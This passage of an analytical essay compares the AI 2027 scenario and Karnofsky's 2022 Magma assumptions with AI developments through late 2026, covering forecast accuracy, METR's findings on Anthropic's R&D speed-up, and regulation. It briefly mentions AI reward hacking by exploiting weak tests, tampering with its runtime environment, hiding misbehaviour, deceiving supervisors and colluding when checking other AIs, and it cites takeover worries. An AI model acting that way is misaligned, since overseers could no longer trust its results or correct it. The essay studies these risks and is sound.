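FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) reviewed the scenario from the viewpoint of forecasters who had been the most cautious contributors to its timelines. It found an "unnerving number of parallels" with real events. In the story, training an AI to code also makes it a good hacker, and Anthropic reported the same of its Mythos model, which it then restricted to about 40 organisations. China has a major role in the story but had hardly featured in real events. FutureSearch moved its forecast for when AI would outperform the best company engineers from 2032 to 2031.

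Some of the parallels are loose. In the story, officials sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the US defence secretary's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which a judge then blocked. In both cases, a government treats caution about AI as disloyalty, but a reader who looks for themes this broad after the fact will find many matches. FutureSearch concedes that a story is hard to score because nobody can measure how many of its details were right.

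AI Futures Project reported that the authors graded the scenario again in August and got 70% to 90%, up from 65%, but under different rules. They had dropped the predictions about test scores in mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and about computing power in late 2025. They also skipped a prediction about a Chinese company's computing power for lack of data. Dropping old predictions is reasonable when the question is how fast things are moving now, but without a second score under the old rules, readers can't tell how much of the rise came from events.

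They reported their misses openly. In the scenario, China's government merges its AI projects in mid-2026, and OpenBrain becomes secure against criminal gangs and disloyal staff. As far as they could tell, neither had happened. Their worst error was about how much the public would care about AI. They thought AI had become more prominent and wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey. That is a fair question, but they should have asked it before seeing the survey's results.

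In November, AI's effect on AI progress moved five months ahead of the scenario, according to calculations by Lifland and colleagues. The calculations used METR's estimates for Anthropic, described earlier, that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On those estimates, AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

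The scenario's authors judged that the world was behind the scenario on average in August and ahead of it on one central measure in November. These findings are compatible because the August figure averages many quantities, while the November figure covers a single quantity at one company. The November figure is also hard to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news article, reports that METR wouldn't rule out a rate anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old one, which would put AI's share between 1.2 and 2.6. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate progress, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish,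 an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said that the details could help others go faster.

### How forecasters did on 2025

The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed predictions from people who answered specific questions without writing a story, which allows a comparison with scenario forecasts. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted where AI would be a year later. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

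| Question about the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
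| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting scores while the survey was open, to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified.)

The group's forecasts of test scores were mostly good, but it underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. The revenue error came partly from an outdated starting figure and partly from growth of about 4.8 times in a year, which few had expected.

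The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI abolished the category in April 2025. Questions that rely on a company's own ratings may become impossible to resolve when the company changes its rules.

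People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on short-term forecasts as those who expected them later. A year or two of grading may therefore not show whose long-range view is right, since two people can predict the same test scores for next year and disagree completely about what those scores mean.

### Karnofsky's assumptions in late 2026

Events can also show whether a company today is in the situation Karnofsky described in 2022.

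Karnofsky assumed that Magma would train its AI by trial and error, with human approval as the reward. He was right about trial and error, but the reward often no longer depends on human approval. Kokotajlo told Collier that companies built their agents with purpose-made practice environments of maths, coding and web research problems. A program can mark many of those answers, so an AI may gain more from exploiting a badly written test than from impressing a careless person. Karnofsky's example of an AI that tampers with the environment in which its code runs fits this better than his picture of people giving a thumbs up or down.

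He also assumed that Magma's leaders would have good reason to expect something like PASTA within about a year. Some well-informed people now think so. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published by Defense One on 19 November, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Others are far less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

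*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports METR's finding that research at Anthropic, which people still direct, advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous AI contributions. METR saw "some signs" that AI would soon have a larger autonomous role. It also saw no significant obstacles to further progress over the next year, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Cotra, who invented Magma and now works at METR, said that by her reading Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her and adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. Transformative AI may therefore be near, but "knowably near" is too strong, because even specialists with privileged access were surprised,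 and the public can't see most of what surprised them.

The 6 to 24 months of room for delay looks much too long for one company. The February estimate put the gap between the top American companies at 0 to 2 months, which would give the leader little time to delay. Epoch AI finds that a different company takes the lead in capability about every seven weeks. Karnofsky's other possible reason for delay was that competitors might be equally cautious, and there is some sign of that. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned release of a new model over safety concerns. Anthropic's own progress was speeding up when its chief executive called for a slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but The Indian Express notes that President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang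 disagreed.

A joint delay could last longer. AI Futures Project cites an analysis that puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. If every leading American company stopped at once and Chinese companies kept going at their present speed, the Americans would have roughly seven months before they lost their lead. That is just inside Karnofsky's range, but a company that stopped alone would not have that long.

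He expected people to understand little of what goes on inside AI systems, and this still seems right. *AI 2027* described researchers in late 2025 who couldn't look inside a model to check whether its honesty was genuine or superficial. When its authors graded that passage in February, they questioned the claim about embarrassing incidents but not the one about looking inside a model.

No existing body has the standing Karnofsky imagined for IAIA. METR comes closest to the weakest version he allowed, a nonprofit that companies let in voluntarily. It reached its own conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic invited it and could censor non-public information, and no government has to act on its findings. Anthropic has also promised to admit embedded outside evaluators. ETV Bharat reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

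### The assumptions rewritten

The following paragraph illustrates how the assumptions might read if someone wrote them in late November 2026. It is not a forecast.

> Magma is one of several American companies whose best systems are within two months of each other. It trains AI by trial and error on long tasks, and software often decides the reward. AI has roughly doubled the pace of its research, though people still make the most important contributions. Its leaders think AI could automate that research within 18 months, but informed outsiders disagree widely. Magma can't tell from a model's internals whether the model is honest. It can delay alone for a few weeks before a competitor overtakes it, while the leading American companies together could delay for about six months. An outside evaluator examines Magma at its invitation and publishes what Magma permits. The American government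 knows all this and opposes a slowdown.

Several of Karnofsky's conclusions would change. In his scenario, Magma uses its lead to test and improve its AI before deployment. With a lead of only weeks, Magma would have time only for tests it had already prepared, so work on inventing new ones has to begin now. His advice to seek deals with competitors would become much more urgent, since a deal would be the only way for Magma to get the time he assumed it had.

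The 2022 view that it was too early to push for a regulator is also hard to defend, because an agency takes years to hire staff and gain trust, and the rewritten scenario may not last that long. Waiting until the need is obvious would probably mean having no regulator, though this doesn't settle what the regulator should do.

Other conclusions hold up well. Magma still needs strong security, ways to catch misbehaviour that AI hides, and AI systems that check one another. These measures never depended on a long lead, and they matter more because the tools for reading models' internals are weak.

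### Whether this is the feedback Karnofsky hoped for

Checking the assumptions has been useful. Anyone who compares the 2022 list with the situation in 2026 can see that the assumed lead has shrunk and trace which advice depended on it. This requires only clearly stated assumptions.

Events have tested the forecasts, but the results are hard to interpret. In August, the AI Futures Project got similar dates from three ways of estimating when AI would automate coding, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Less than three months later, METR's estimate surprised the group. The agreement between the methods was weaker evidence than it looked, because the same few people had chosen the inputs to all three. They found this out only because they had published a probability that could be checked against events. But their dates had moved later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026, and a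 forecaster who revises with each new result may be learning or only reacting.

Events have so far provided little feedback on the strategic advice that nearcasting was meant to produce. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause did show that a voluntary commitment may not survive competition. But nobody knows yet whether Magma's tests would catch a deceptive system that is more capable than its supervisors, or whether AI systems would collude when asked to check one another. Researchers can get partial answers from today's models, but the full test would come only with the kind of AI that the advice is about, and by then a wrong answer could do serious harm.
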